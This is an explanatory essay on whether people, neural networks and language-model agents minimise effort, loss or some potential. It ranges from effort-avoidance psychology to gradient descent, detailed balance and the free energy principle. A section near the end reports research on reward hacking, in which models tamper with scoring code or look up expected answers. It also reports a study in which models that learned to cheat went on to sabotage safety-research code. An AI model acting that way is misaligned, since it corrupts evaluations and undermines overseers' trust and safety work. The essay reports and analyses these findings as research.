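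In a large study using this task, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier pattern 65% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. But people who noticed the difference and minimised effort would have chosen it nearly every time. The participants were also slightly more accurate with the easier pattern (95% against 93%), so some may have been avoiding mistakes instead of effort. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* notes that several participants detect the difference in demand, and cites some evidence that noticing it makes them avoid the harder option more.

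Whether people prefer the easier option depends heavily on the task. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, the harder option required people to judge quantities, while the easier one only required them to follow a colour cue. Forty-six participants (92%) chose the easier option more often. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, researchers adjusted the difficulty to each person's skill. When the two levels were fairly close, people were mostly indifferent, and some preferred the harder one. *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* allows for such differences by modelling two kinds of people, those who prefer the options they perform best on and those who prefer the ones they perform worst on.

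People sometimes give up money, or even accept physical pain, to avoid mental work. Otto and colleagues cite experiments in which people did this to avoid the hardest levels of the N-back task. In this task, people watch a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. When N is 3, they have to keep three letters in mind and update them with each new letter.

### Does effort feel bad?

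Choices don't directly show how effort feels, so *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined people's ratings of 358 tasks, which ranged from laboratory tests to flight simulations and surgery. The 4,670 participants rated the tasks afterwards on the NASA Task Load Index. One item asks how hard they had to work, and another asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were. On a 100-point scale, each extra point of effort went with 0.85 extra points of these negative feelings (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96).

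David and colleagues tested whether the relationship varied with 15 features of the people and tasks, including education, experience, feedback and freedom to decide how to do the task. Only continent made a clear difference, with a weaker relationship in Asia than in Europe or North America. They concluded that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

This conclusion goes further than the data. The analysis compares the average ratings of different tasks, so it shows that people find more effortful tasks more frustrating, not that the effort causes the frustration. Repeated failure at a task could make people report both more effort and more frustration. David and colleagues found that ten of their other variables didn't explain the relationship, but failure wasn't among them. The average negative rating was also only 34.6 out of 100, so most of these tasks were not very unpleasant.

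Grund, Roelle and Schmid argue in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026) that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone is thinking. A chess player absorbed in an even game may think intensely without finding it a struggle. They also say it is unclear whether the studies included activities people had started of their own accord. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that in such activities, more effort goes with less negative feeling. This second point matters most here, because a claim about all human effort needs evidence from activities people choose as well as tasks researchers give them.

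### People who look for work

In 2018, Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called the opposing evidence the "effort paradox". People tend to avoid effort, but at least some of them sometimes enjoy it. For example, millions of people choose to play chess. David and colleagues suggest that chess players enjoy the game despite the effort rather than because of it.

Training can change how willing an animal is to work. In an experiment that David and colleagues describe, five rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times to earn a reward, while another five had to do so only once. When the researchers later gave both groups a lever to press, the rats that had worked harder in the alley put more effort into pressing it. One explanation is that effort becomes rewarding in itself after enough rewards have followed it. But the experiment measured only behaviour, so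 it can't show whether the rats enjoyed working or just minded it less.

People also differ in what psychologists call the need for cognition. Those who score highly agree with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve." Some studies have found that they enjoy demanding tasks more, while others have found no relationship. Effort can also add to the value of a result. Bijleveld told Radboud University that AI may spare people annoying mental work but leave them with less rewarding results, because working hard on something makes it more meaningful.

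Doing nothing can be unpleasant. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock. All of them had earlier felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid it, yet 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

Some people in the N-back experiments accepted pain to avoid hard thinking, while some in Wilson's study accepted it to escape idle thinking. Wilson's result is evidence against the idea that people want as little stimulation as possible. It is weaker evidence that they seek mental effort, since pressing a button takes hardly any. Some participants may have found it hard to keep themselves entertained, which would make the shock the easier option.

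### What makes effort costly?

If effort uses few joules, its unpleasantness needs another explanation. One of several that Otto and colleagues compare is that effort has an opportunity cost. Someone who is using their working memory for a task can't use it to plan dinner, so the feeling of effort reflects what they are missing. This could explain why dull tasks become tiring, but it doesn't easily explain the N-back task. The value of planning dinner is the same whether N is 2 or 3, yet people find 3 more effortful. One could reply that the harder level leaves less room for other thoughts, but Otto and colleagues worry that this makes the theory too easy to fit to the data.

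A second explanation measures effort as the KL divergence between a person's beliefs before and after they process some information. Picking the right answer from two equally likely ones takes 1 bit, and picking it from eight takes 3 bits. This is a measure of information, but the theory's supporters link it to energy by arguing that changing beliefs requires a physical process. Otto and colleagues caution that the same divergence could take different amounts of energy depending on how neurons encode the beliefs.

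Another approach treats the brain as a network and calculates how strongly one area must drive the others to reach a given pattern of activity. Controlled thinking corresponds to patterns that are hard to reach or sustain. Researchers call the required input "energy", but in these models it is usually the sum of the squared inputs over time, not energy in joules. This sum is closely related to the KL divergence because, as with the bead on a spring, the divergence added by steering grows with the square of the push.

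Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, defend a role for metabolic energy, proposing that the brain limits its activity to protect a small reserve of glycogen, a form of stored glucose, in the cells that support neurons. This reserve can run low even when the brain's total energy use hardly changes. Their model accounts for the effects of both rewards and low blood sugar on mental work. But the modelled brain uses its reserve where it brings the most benefit, so it doesn't simply minimise energy.

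Otto and colleagues also discuss "flow", in which people concentrate deeply without feeling much effort. They mention the idea that the feeling of effort reflects how little progress someone seems to be making for the energy they spend. For example, a musician stuck on a difficult bar may feel a strain that one who is playing well does not, even if both are concentrating equally hard.

### Effort as a price

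Suppose one task has a reward of 10 and takes 6 units of effort, and another has a reward of 3 and takes 1 unit. Someone who minimises only effort takes the easier task if they have to choose one, and neither if they can refuse both. Someone who subtracts effort from reward values the harder task at 4 and the easier one at 2, so they take the harder one.

The same rule also produces effort avoidance. If both tasks have a reward of 10, their net values are 4 and 9, and the person chooses the easier one, as Hull's law predicts. Tiredness can be modelled as a greater weight on effort. If the harder task has a reward of 10 and the easier one a reward of 3, doubling the weight makes their net values −2 and 1, so the person chooses the easier one. Quadrupling it makes both values negative, and the person does nothing.

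The expected value of control theory, which Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2013, applies this reasoning to how hard someone concentrates. For each level of control, the brain estimates

expected value = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of control,

and it adopts the level with the highest total. In the following example, success pays either 10 or 4 and failure pays nothing.

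| Concentration | Chance of success | Cost | Net value if success pays 10 | Net value if success pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Low | 60% | 1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 85% | 3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| High | 90% | 6 | 3.0 | −2.4 |

The best level of effort is medium for the larger reward and low for the smaller one. If the task is impossible, no amount of effort will succeed, so the best choice is not to try. David and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this pattern. People faced a mental task at one of four difficulty levels, and their cardiovascular response, a sign of effort, increased over the first three. At the fourth, where success was impossible, they tried less hard.

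Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, extends the calculation to choosing how to think. Suppose a quick estimate is right 80% of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, while a careful calculation is right 99% of the time and takes 4. For a prize of 10, measured in the same units, the estimate is worth 7 on average after subtracting the effort, and the careful calculation is worth 5.9. For a prize of 100, the estimate is worth 79 and the careful calculation 95. A person who guesses the price of lunch but works out a mortgage carefully may be making good use of limited time and attention in both cases.

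These models can describe people who seek effort by adding a reward for it. If someone enjoys a difficult puzzle enough, its net value is positive even without a prize. But a hidden enjoyment, like the self-predictions that Sun and Firestone criticised, can explain any choice after the fact. Otto and colleagues point out that theories of this kind take the cost of effort as an input and don't explain where it comes from.

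One way to test them is to measure how strongly people avoid effort in one situation and use the result to predict their choices in another. Researchers have begun the measuring. Otto and colleagues cite an experiment that recorded the wages people demanded for slightly different N-back tasks, and found that resisting distractors was among the parts that raised those wages most. Predicting choices from one task to another looks harder. David and colleagues note that different tests of effort-based choice correlate only weakly, so someone who avoids effort in one test may not avoid it in the next. We would expect stronger correlations if all the tests measured a single load that people try to minimise.

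## Do trained AI systems obey a minimisation law?

Engineers can study this question more directly than psychologists, because they can record an AI system's loss, computation and electricity use separately. They train a language model by adjusting its weights to lower its loss, usually the average surprisal of the next word. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the model isn't lowering its training loss when it answers a question. The chips use electricity in both phases, whether or not the loss falls. A claim that AI systems minimise some quantity could therefore be about the training process, the trained model's behaviour or the electricity used, and each claim needs its own evidence.

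### A network that has an energy

Some networks really do run downhill on an energy. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a memory made of many simple units, which can recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Each unit s_i is either +1 or −1, and w_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The energy is

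E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j.

The units update one at a time. Unit i adds up its weighted inputs, h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j, and takes the sign of the total. If w_ij = w_ji and no unit connects to itself, the part of the energy that involves unit i is −s_i h_i. When the unit flips, this part goes from +|h_i| to −|h_i|, so the energy falls by 2|h_i|. Because the energy never rises and the number of possible states is finite, the network must eventually stop changing.

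Suppose three units store the pattern (+, +, −), with w₁₂ = 1 and w₁₃ = w₂₃ = −1. The damaged copy (+, −, −) has an energy of 1. The second unit's input is 2, so it flips to +, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy by 4, to −3.

Symmetry is essential here. If the first of two units copies the second, but the second does the opposite of the first, updating them in turn takes the pair from (+, +) to (+, −), (−, −), (−, +) and back to (+, +) forever. No energy function can fall at every step of a loop. Even symmetric networks can cycle if all the units update at once. Two units that copy each other will then alternate between (+, −) and (−, +) forever if they start in either state.

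A Hopfield network's energy is a mathematical function, not a physical energy measured in joules. The proof that this energy never increases as the network updates assumes symmetric connections, so it doesn't cover most modern networks. In the transformers behind today's language models, signals pass through the layers in one direction, so the connections aren't symmetric.

### Going downhill on a loss

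Gradient descent applies to almost any network. To first order, a step of size η lowers the loss by η times the squared slope. For the earlier loss of (w − 3)², starting at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the estimated drop is 3.6 and the actual drop is 3.24. The estimate fails for large steps. With a step size of 1, w jumps between 0 and 6 and the loss stays at 9. With a larger step size, the loss grows.

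Gradient descent with tiny steps slows down as it approaches 3 and never passes it. The least-action path for the same loss would overshoot 3 and swing back, like the marble in the smooth bowl.

Gradient descent can still have a Lagrangian of some kind. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, note that researchers can use the Lagrangian formalism when the steps are infinitely small. One simple choice, for a loss V(w), is

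L = ½ẇ² + ½V′(w)².

The Lagrangian L equals ½(ẇ + V′)² minus the rate at which V changes. The second term's contribution to the action depends only on the path's endpoints, so between fixed endpoints the action is least when ẇ = −V′, which is gradient descent. But L also equals ½(ẇ − V′)² plus the rate at which V changes, so gradient ascent has the least action between its own endpoints, and a program that raises the score has the same Lagrangian as one that lowers it.

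### A hidden preference for small solutions

The best argument that training minimises something besides the loss comes from problems with many solutions. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is the squared difference between x + 2y and 5. Every point on the line x + 2y = 5 has zero loss, including (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). Gradient descent always moves in the direction (1, 2) or the opposite one. From (0, 0) it ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the solutions. The loss has no term that penalises large weights, so this minimisation seems to come from the algorithm itself.

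But gradient descent from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8), whose squared weights add up to 12.2 instead of 5. In problems like this one, it finds the solution nearest to its starting point, which is the smallest solution only if it started at zero.

The result also depends on the units and the algorithm. If the engineer stores y in units ten times larger, so that the program adjusts z = y/10, gradient descent from zero ends near x = 0.01 and y = 2.49. Adam, the algorithm that Guo and Schölkopf tried to derive from least action, rescales the gradient of each weight separately. From zero, it would move x and y equally and end near x = 1.67 and y = 1.67.

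An engineer who wants small weights regardless of the starting point can add a penalty on their size to the objective. Adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error makes gradient descent end near (0.99, 1.98) from any starting point. The weights are then reliably small because the objective explicitly penalises large ones.

### What noise adds

Engineers usually estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time, so training is noisy. Suppose the data are 2 and 4 in equal numbers, the loss for each example is half its squared distance from w, and the program uses one random example per step. With a step size of 0.1, w keeps fluctuating around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.23 instead of settling there, much as the microscopic weight on a spring keeps jiggling.

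Noise can also push the weights in a particular direction. Ziyin and colleagues show that training with finite steps approximately descends the sum of the loss and an extra term, which equals a quarter of the step size times the average squared gradient. They call the push from this term an "entropic force".

A model that multiplies two weights, u and v, illustrates the effect. If the right answer is 6, then (1, 6), (2, 3) and many other pairs work equally well. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent keeps u² − v² fixed, so the starting weights determine which pair it reaches. Starting from (1, 2) it ends near (2.16, 2.77), and from (1, 5) it ends near (1.19, 5.04). With finite steps of size η, each update multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error. If the examples are noisy, r never stays at zero, so u² − v² keeps shrinking towards zero and both runs drift towards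 (2.45, 2.45). With a step size of 0.01 and errors of about 1, u² − v² shrinks by about 0.01% per update, which removes more than 99% of it over 50,000 updates.

So noise can remove the dependence on the starting point that undermined the economy described earlier. Ziyin and colleagues use this to explain why separately trained networks often represent data in similar ways. They also found that when they cut the step size for an image-recognition network after 100 passes through the data, the gradients grew, as expected if large steps had been penalising large gradients.

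This is some of the best evidence that training minimises something its designers didn't write down. But the quantity changes with the step size and the algorithm, so it isn't one law for all learners. Its "entropy" also differs from entropy in physics, because it measures the size of the gradients and training tends to reduce it.

### Loss and electricity

The program that raised (w − 3)² and the one that lowered it would use practically the same electricity. A program that has already reached the lowest loss also uses as much electricity for its next step as it did for its first.

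Physics does set a lower limit on the entropy produced by some kinds of learning. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2016) studies model neurons whose weights change under random thermal noise, and proves that the information they learn can't exceed the entropy produced in changing the weights. At 300 kelvin, learning a trillion bits would produce entropy equivalent to at least about 3 billionths of a joule. A chip that draws 700 watts uses that much energy in about 4 trillionths of a second. As with useless memory in the brain, the limit is so far below actual energy use that it can't explain how engineers train AI systems or what those systems learn.

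### A least-action principle for language-model agents

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* that agents built on language models tend to behave like a physical system in equilibrium. They use a "least action principle" to estimate a potential that the agents seem to descend.

In Song and colleagues' main experiment, a model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and has to produce another such word. Given WIZARDS, for example, it might answer BUZZY, which then becomes the next prompt. The team collected 20,000 answers from each of GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted how often each word led to every other word.

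A system is in detailed balance if, in the long run, it moves from f to g as often as from g to f. An agent that usually goes from A to B, from B to C and from C to A isn't, because it circulates. If each of those moves has a probability of 0.9 and each reverse move 0.1, the probability of going round the loop one way is 0.729 and the other way 0.001. In detailed balance these would be equal for every loop, and each state would have a potential V such that

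ln [P(f→g)/P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g).

The "action" is a score that the researchers use to estimate V. It adds up P(f→g) exp(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2) over all pairs of states, so it is high when the agent often moves to a state with a higher potential. Suppose an agent goes from A to B with probability 0.4 and from B to A with probability 0.1. The action is lowest, at 0.4, when V(A) is 1.39 higher than V(B). If the two probabilities were swapped, so that the agent preferred A, the lowest action would still be 0.4, but V(B) would be 1.39 higher than V(A).

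The researchers, not the agent, minimise this action, by adjusting V until it fits the agent's moves. Unlike an action in mechanics, it isn't a sum over time along a path. Song and colleagues acknowledge that standard transformers have no explicit energy, so any energy has to be reconstructed afterwards.

### What the agents did

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words in its 20,000 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13. Claude's results are weak evidence about detailed balance because its repeated two-way moves were all between ATTITUDE and one other word. Such moves form no loops, so some potential will always fit them.

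GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words, enough for a real test. Song and colleagues found 140 sets of three words in which the model moved between every pair in both directions. Going round each loop of three words was about equally probable in either direction, within measurement error. This is strong evidence because the test doesn't use a fitted potential.

The researchers also studied an agent that used several language models to propose formulas for a dataset. It made 50,228 recorded moves among 7,484 formulas. For this agent and several others, they measured how well differences in the fitted potential correlated with the logarithms of the probability ratios. They compared each correlation with a "floor" from data with scrambled destinations and a "ceiling" from simulated data that obeyed detailed balance.

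| Task | Pairs of states | Correlation | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
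| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the last two tasks, the model had to predict a number from a meaningless string, and the program used that number to generate the next string. The low correlations in these tasks show that detailed balance isn't automatic. The other tasks come closer to it, but the five-letter words fall well short of the ceiling, and two of the tasks have very few pairs. Song and colleagues often use the phrase "a tendency", which is about right, but their suggestion of a universal law goes much further than these tasks can support.

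### What else would produce detailed balance?

Song and colleagues suggest that a language model may have learned a potential instead of rules and strategies, and that this potential may reflect "how far the LLM perceives it to be from the goal". But in the main task, the letters of every valid word add up to 100, so all valid words meet the goal equally well. ATTITUDE is no closer to the goal than BUZZY, yet it has the lowest potential for Claude and Gemini.

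A simpler explanation is that the models produce certain words more often than others. Suppose an agent ignores the prompt and picks from three words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the long run, a fraction 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of its steps go from the first word to the second, and the same fraction go from the second to the first. The same holds for every pair, so the agent obeys detailed balance exactly. So does an agent that weights each word by its popularity and by its similarity to the current one, provided that similarity is the same in both directions.

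Further evidence from Song and colleagues fits this explanation. They started 100 chains from different words, including nonsense strings such as ZZXX. Within ten steps, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's had reached ATTITUDE.

Bayesian guessing would also produce detailed balance. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, their program picked a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each, expecting the answers to converge on GPT-4's prior beliefs about lifespans.

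Write h for the predicted lifespan, d for the age in the next prompt and h′ for the next prediction. If GPT-4 draws each answer from the correct posterior, the long-run frequency of going from h to h′ by way of d is

p(h) p(d|h) p(h′|d) = p(d) p(h|d) p(h′|d).

Swapping h and h′ leaves the right side unchanged, so the chain of predictions satisfies detailed balance. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that this method assumes answers are drawn from a shared posterior, and distinguishes random from deterministic decision patterns. A model that always gave its single best guess would violate the assumption.

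The formula-writing agent is harder to explain by favourites alone, because some of its formulas fit the data better than others. Song and colleagues found a potential with 49 parameters, based on features such as a formula's complexity. Of the agent's 9,769 more probable moves, about 70% lowered this potential and 26% raised it. But they stress that formulas with a lower potential don't necessarily fit the data better. The potential seems to describe which formulas language models tend to write, rather than progress on the task.

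What counts as a state also affects whether a language model looks like a system in equilibrium. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) compares the probability a model gives a text with the probability it gives the same text in reverse order. If "The glass fell. It broke." is 100 times as probable as "It broke. The glass fell.", the logarithm of the ratio is 4.6 nats. Sagawa calls the average of this logarithm the entropy production. Under detailed balance, it would be zero in the long run.

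When every token (a word or piece of a word) is reversed, the entropy production mostly reflects broken grammar. When Sagawa reversed whole sentences instead, it tended to be larger for texts that describe causes and effects in order. He found this with both GPT-2, an old and small model, and the larger Qwen3-4B-Base. This is compatible with the work of Song and colleagues, who treat a complete answer as one step and ignore how the model wrote it. But it means equilibrium is at most a feature of certain summaries of what a language model does. The entropy production also isn't heat, since a chip uses about the same power to process the sentences in either order.

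### Do reasoning models save computation?

If trained systems generally tended to save effort, we would expect to see this in how much they compute before answering. A standard transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so a model that writes out its reasoning increases its computation mainly by writing more tokens.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reward depended on getting the answer right and using the required format. During training, the model became more successful by using more computation. Its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

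For example, suppose a model can write 500 tokens and be right 40% of the time, or write 5,000 tokens and be right 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and there is no length penalty, the long response scores higher on average. If the reward subtracts 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, the short response averages 0.35 and the long one 0.2, so training favours the short one. If the penalty is only 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, the long response scores higher again. On an easy question where both are almost always right, a reward with no length penalty gives the model no reason to prefer the short response.

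Reasoning models seem to waste computation on easy questions. At the end of 2024, Xingyu Chen and colleagues reported that such models would work through several solutions to a question as simple as 2 + 3, even though the first was usually correct. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found that on some tasks, such as simple counting questions with distracting details, models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer.

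Some of the extra length came from the training algorithm. Zichen Liu and colleagues noticed in 2025 that DeepSeek's method divided the credit or blame for a response by its length. If a wrong answer has a total blame of 1, each token receives 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discouraged long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers grew less.

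Engineers can also train a model to use less computation by penalising long responses. For Kimi k1.5, released in January 2025, Moonshot AI compared the lengths of several responses to the same question. A correct response gained up to half a point for being short or lost up to half a point for being long. A wrong response could lose points for length but not gain them, because rewarding short wrong answers might have taught the model to give up quickly. The company introduced the penalty gradually because it could slow learning at the start. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck instead rewarded a model for matching a length stated in the prompt, so the same model could write more or less on request.

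These results fit a trade-off between effort and benefit better than a law of least effort. A model that minimised only computation would answer with a single token. How much computation a trained model saves depends on how heavily engineers penalise length.

### Do reward-trained models pursue reward?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't assume a model trained with reward will have reward as its goal. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the model's weights. If a response gets a high reward, the algorithm makes the computations that produced it more likely to recur. The model may never receive the number as an input, and it keeps behaving as trained after the rewards stop.

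An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues illustrates the difference between being shaped by a reward and pursuing it. They trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin at the far right of each level gave a reward. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the far right. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent learned.

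Turner's argument is compatible with a model coming to pursue reward. If a model understands that a program will score its work, training could reinforce the strategy of trying to raise the score. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, makes this more than a theoretical possibility. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that recent models sometimes tampered with the scoring code or looked up the expected answer instead of solving the task.

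Cheating alone doesn't show that reward is the model's goal. If cheating earned rewards during training, the algorithm would have reinforced it, and the model might have learned a habit of passing tests by any available means. The case for a more general goal is stronger when a model looks for the scoring program in an unfamiliar task, where no past reward could have taught it that trick. Even then, its goal might be to pass the test rather than to receive the number the training algorithm uses.

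Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that how cheating was presented in training also affected a model's behaviour elsewhere. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations, such as by sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers described cheating as acceptable in the training prompts, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

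The reward was the same in both cases and favoured the same cheating, but the models generalised differently. This supports Turner's view that the reward doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. It also suggests that we can't reliably infer a model's goal from the quantity its training maximised.

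## Can a principle that fits every system explain or justify anything?

Least action predicts how a system will move only once a physicist has supplied a Lagrangian, and physicists can also write Lagrangians for motions that never happen. Physicists still value least action, and supporters of the free energy principle ask critics to judge it by the same standard.

Physicists have good reasons for valuing least action. One rule covers falling balls, light and electric fields, and the Lagrangian also reveals which quantities a system conserves. According to the Euler–Lagrange equation, ∂L/∂ẋ changes at the rate ∂L/∂x. Suppose someone throws a ball across a level field, where x is the distance along the ground and y is the height. The Lagrangian is

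L = ½m(ẋ² + ẏ²) − mgy.

Since x itself doesn't appear in L, ∂L/∂x is zero, and the horizontal momentum mẋ stays constant. This is a simple case of Noether's theorem. The height y does appear, so the vertical momentum changes at the rate −mg. Physicists also use the theorem in reverse to look for new theories. If experiments suggest that nature conserves some quantity, such as electric charge, they can focus on Lagrangians with the matching symmetry, which eliminates most candidates before anyone calculates a motion.

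Friston makes a similar case for the free energy principle. According to Kearney's *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), Friston regards it as a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. Active inference, by contrast, can be false.

*The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) uses the philosophy of science to defend a similar division. A scientific model has a structure, its mathematics, and a construal, which is what its users take the symbols to stand for and how closely they expect the model to match reality. The equation mẍ = −kx has the same structure whether x is the position of a weight on a spring or, with m and k reinterpreted, the charge in an electrical circuit. An experiment can show that a particular spring doesn't obey the equation, but no experiment can refute the equation. Andrews treats the free energy principle as a structure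 of this kind, and argues that both its admirers and its critics have largely misjudged it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a leading critic of the free energy principle, calls it an "unfalsifiable tautology" in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, but adds that the same is true of any proven theorem. Nobody rejects Pythagoras's theorem on the grounds that no triangle could refute it. Byrnes contrasts the principle with a hypothesis about how the cortex and thalamus work, which could be true or false. He objects to treating the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart rate.

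### What does each version forbid?

Physicists reuse a small number of Lagrangians, so each new system tests them. The comparison with least action leaves this out. Suppose a physicist times a falling ball and finds that gravitational acceleration is 10 m/s². With the same value, the Lagrangian for a 1-metre pendulum predicts that a small swing there and back takes 2.0 seconds. If the pendulum took 3 seconds, something would be wrong with the theory or the measurements.

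A "load" usually has no such check. We can say that someone who takes the lift minimised effort, and that someone who takes the stairs minimised boredom or health worries. Each explanation fits because we chose the load after seeing what the person did. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour for the same reason.

Colombo and Wright note in *First principles in the life sciences* that writers have called the free energy principle a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative, and that its status remains unclear. A practical way to separate these descriptions is to ask what evidence would count against each version.

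| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Every system minimises some load | Nothing |
| Every "thing", as Friston defines it, looks as if it lowers variational free energy | Only a mistake in the mathematics |
| An animal acts on a generative model that researchers specified in advance | Behaviour that the model makes very improbable |
| Walkers settle on the step rate that uses the fewest joules | Walkers who keep a rate that uses more |

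The first two claims can't explain why an animal turned left, because they would have been just as true if it had turned right. The last two can be wrong, so we learn something when they succeed.

Some defenders describe the free energy principle as an idealised law. *Response to Karl Friston* compares it with Galileo's law of equal heights, by which a ball that rolls down one slope climbs to the same height on another. Real balls fall short because of friction, but the author doesn't count this against Galileo or Friston. Galileo's law still rules out some results, though. If a ball starts at 1 metre and reaches 80 cm on a rough track, it should get closer to 1 metre on a smoother one. The nearest equivalent for the free energy principle is that systems with less noise stay closer to their path of least action. That path is whatever the system would have done without noise, so the prediction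 doesn't favour one kind of behaviour over another.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov responds point by point and finds none of Byrnes's arguments both valid and strong. His own main worry is about active inference, which he thinks is "doomed" as a general theory of agency because it isn't ready for contextuality, in which the answer to one question depends on which other questions are asked with it. He still expects active inference to be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is.

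This is a reasonable defence of active inference, but it doesn't help the free energy principle, because the principle can't fail a test. Newtonian mechanics predicted a definite orbit for Mercury, and the real orbit differed from it slightly. Because the theory could fail in this way, its success with the other planets was impressive. An active inference model with a specified generative model can fail in the same way.

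Critics also accuse supporters of confusing the map with the territory by treating features of a model as features of the thing modelled. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) argue in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that this accusation is itself a fallacy, because the principle is a model of systems that themselves model their surroundings, so the theory is right to mention models. That would be a good answer if researchers had independent evidence that a given system contains a model.

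Tanabe (2026) points out in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* that a free energy formula doesn't provide that evidence. Tanabe compares networks whose units are either on or off. At each step, every unit copies the state of one unit with, say, 75% reliability. In one network, three units copy each other in a loop. In another, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. If all three units are on, both networks have a 42% chance of staying entirely on, and every other outcome also has the same probability in both networks. They therefore have the same expected free energy if we assume the same preferences and observations.

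But the two networks work differently. If an experimenter turns off the third unit, a different unit will probably be off at the next step in the loop, while in the other network the third unit will probably stay off. To explain how a system works, we need to know what would happen if someone interfered with it, and the free energy score for one state doesn't contain this information.

### The same problem in linguistics

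Surprisal theory, which comes from research on how people read, has a similar weakness. According to the theory, a word is harder to process when it is less expected. More exactly, its difficulty is a constant multiple of its surprisal under some language model, plus a baseline that may depend on the preceding words. Cotterell (2026) argues in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that this claim is empty until someone specifies the language model.

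His proof turns difficulties into probabilities. Suppose a reader has reached "The cat sat on the", and the next word could be "mat", "roof" or "theorem", with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. The method gives each word a weight of e^(−difficulty), then divides each weight by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 nats. Each surprisal is 0.59 below the word's difficulty, so the theory fits perfectly. If readers had found "theorem" the easiest and "mat" the hardest, the same method would have given "theorem" a probability of 0.67, and the theory would have fitted just as well. The method works for a whole language provided that ending a sentence never becomes too difficult, a condition that Cotterell expects any realistic measure to meet.

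Cotterell compares this with an old complaint about evolution. If "the fittest" are whichever organisms reproduce most, "survival of the fittest" means only that the organisms that reproduce most reproduce most. Philosophers of biology answered the complaint in the 1970s by defining fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce, which depends on an organism's body, behaviour and surroundings. For example, a biologist can measure birds' beaks and the hardness of the available seeds before a drought, and predict that birds with stronger beaks will be more likely to survive. The prediction fails if birds with weaker beaks do better.

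For about two decades, surprisal theory had a grounding of this kind. Researchers assumed, often implicitly, that the right language model was the one that best matched the texts people write. They could estimate such a model without measuring anyone's reading, so the theory made a falsifiable prediction that better models of text would be better at predicting which words slow readers down.

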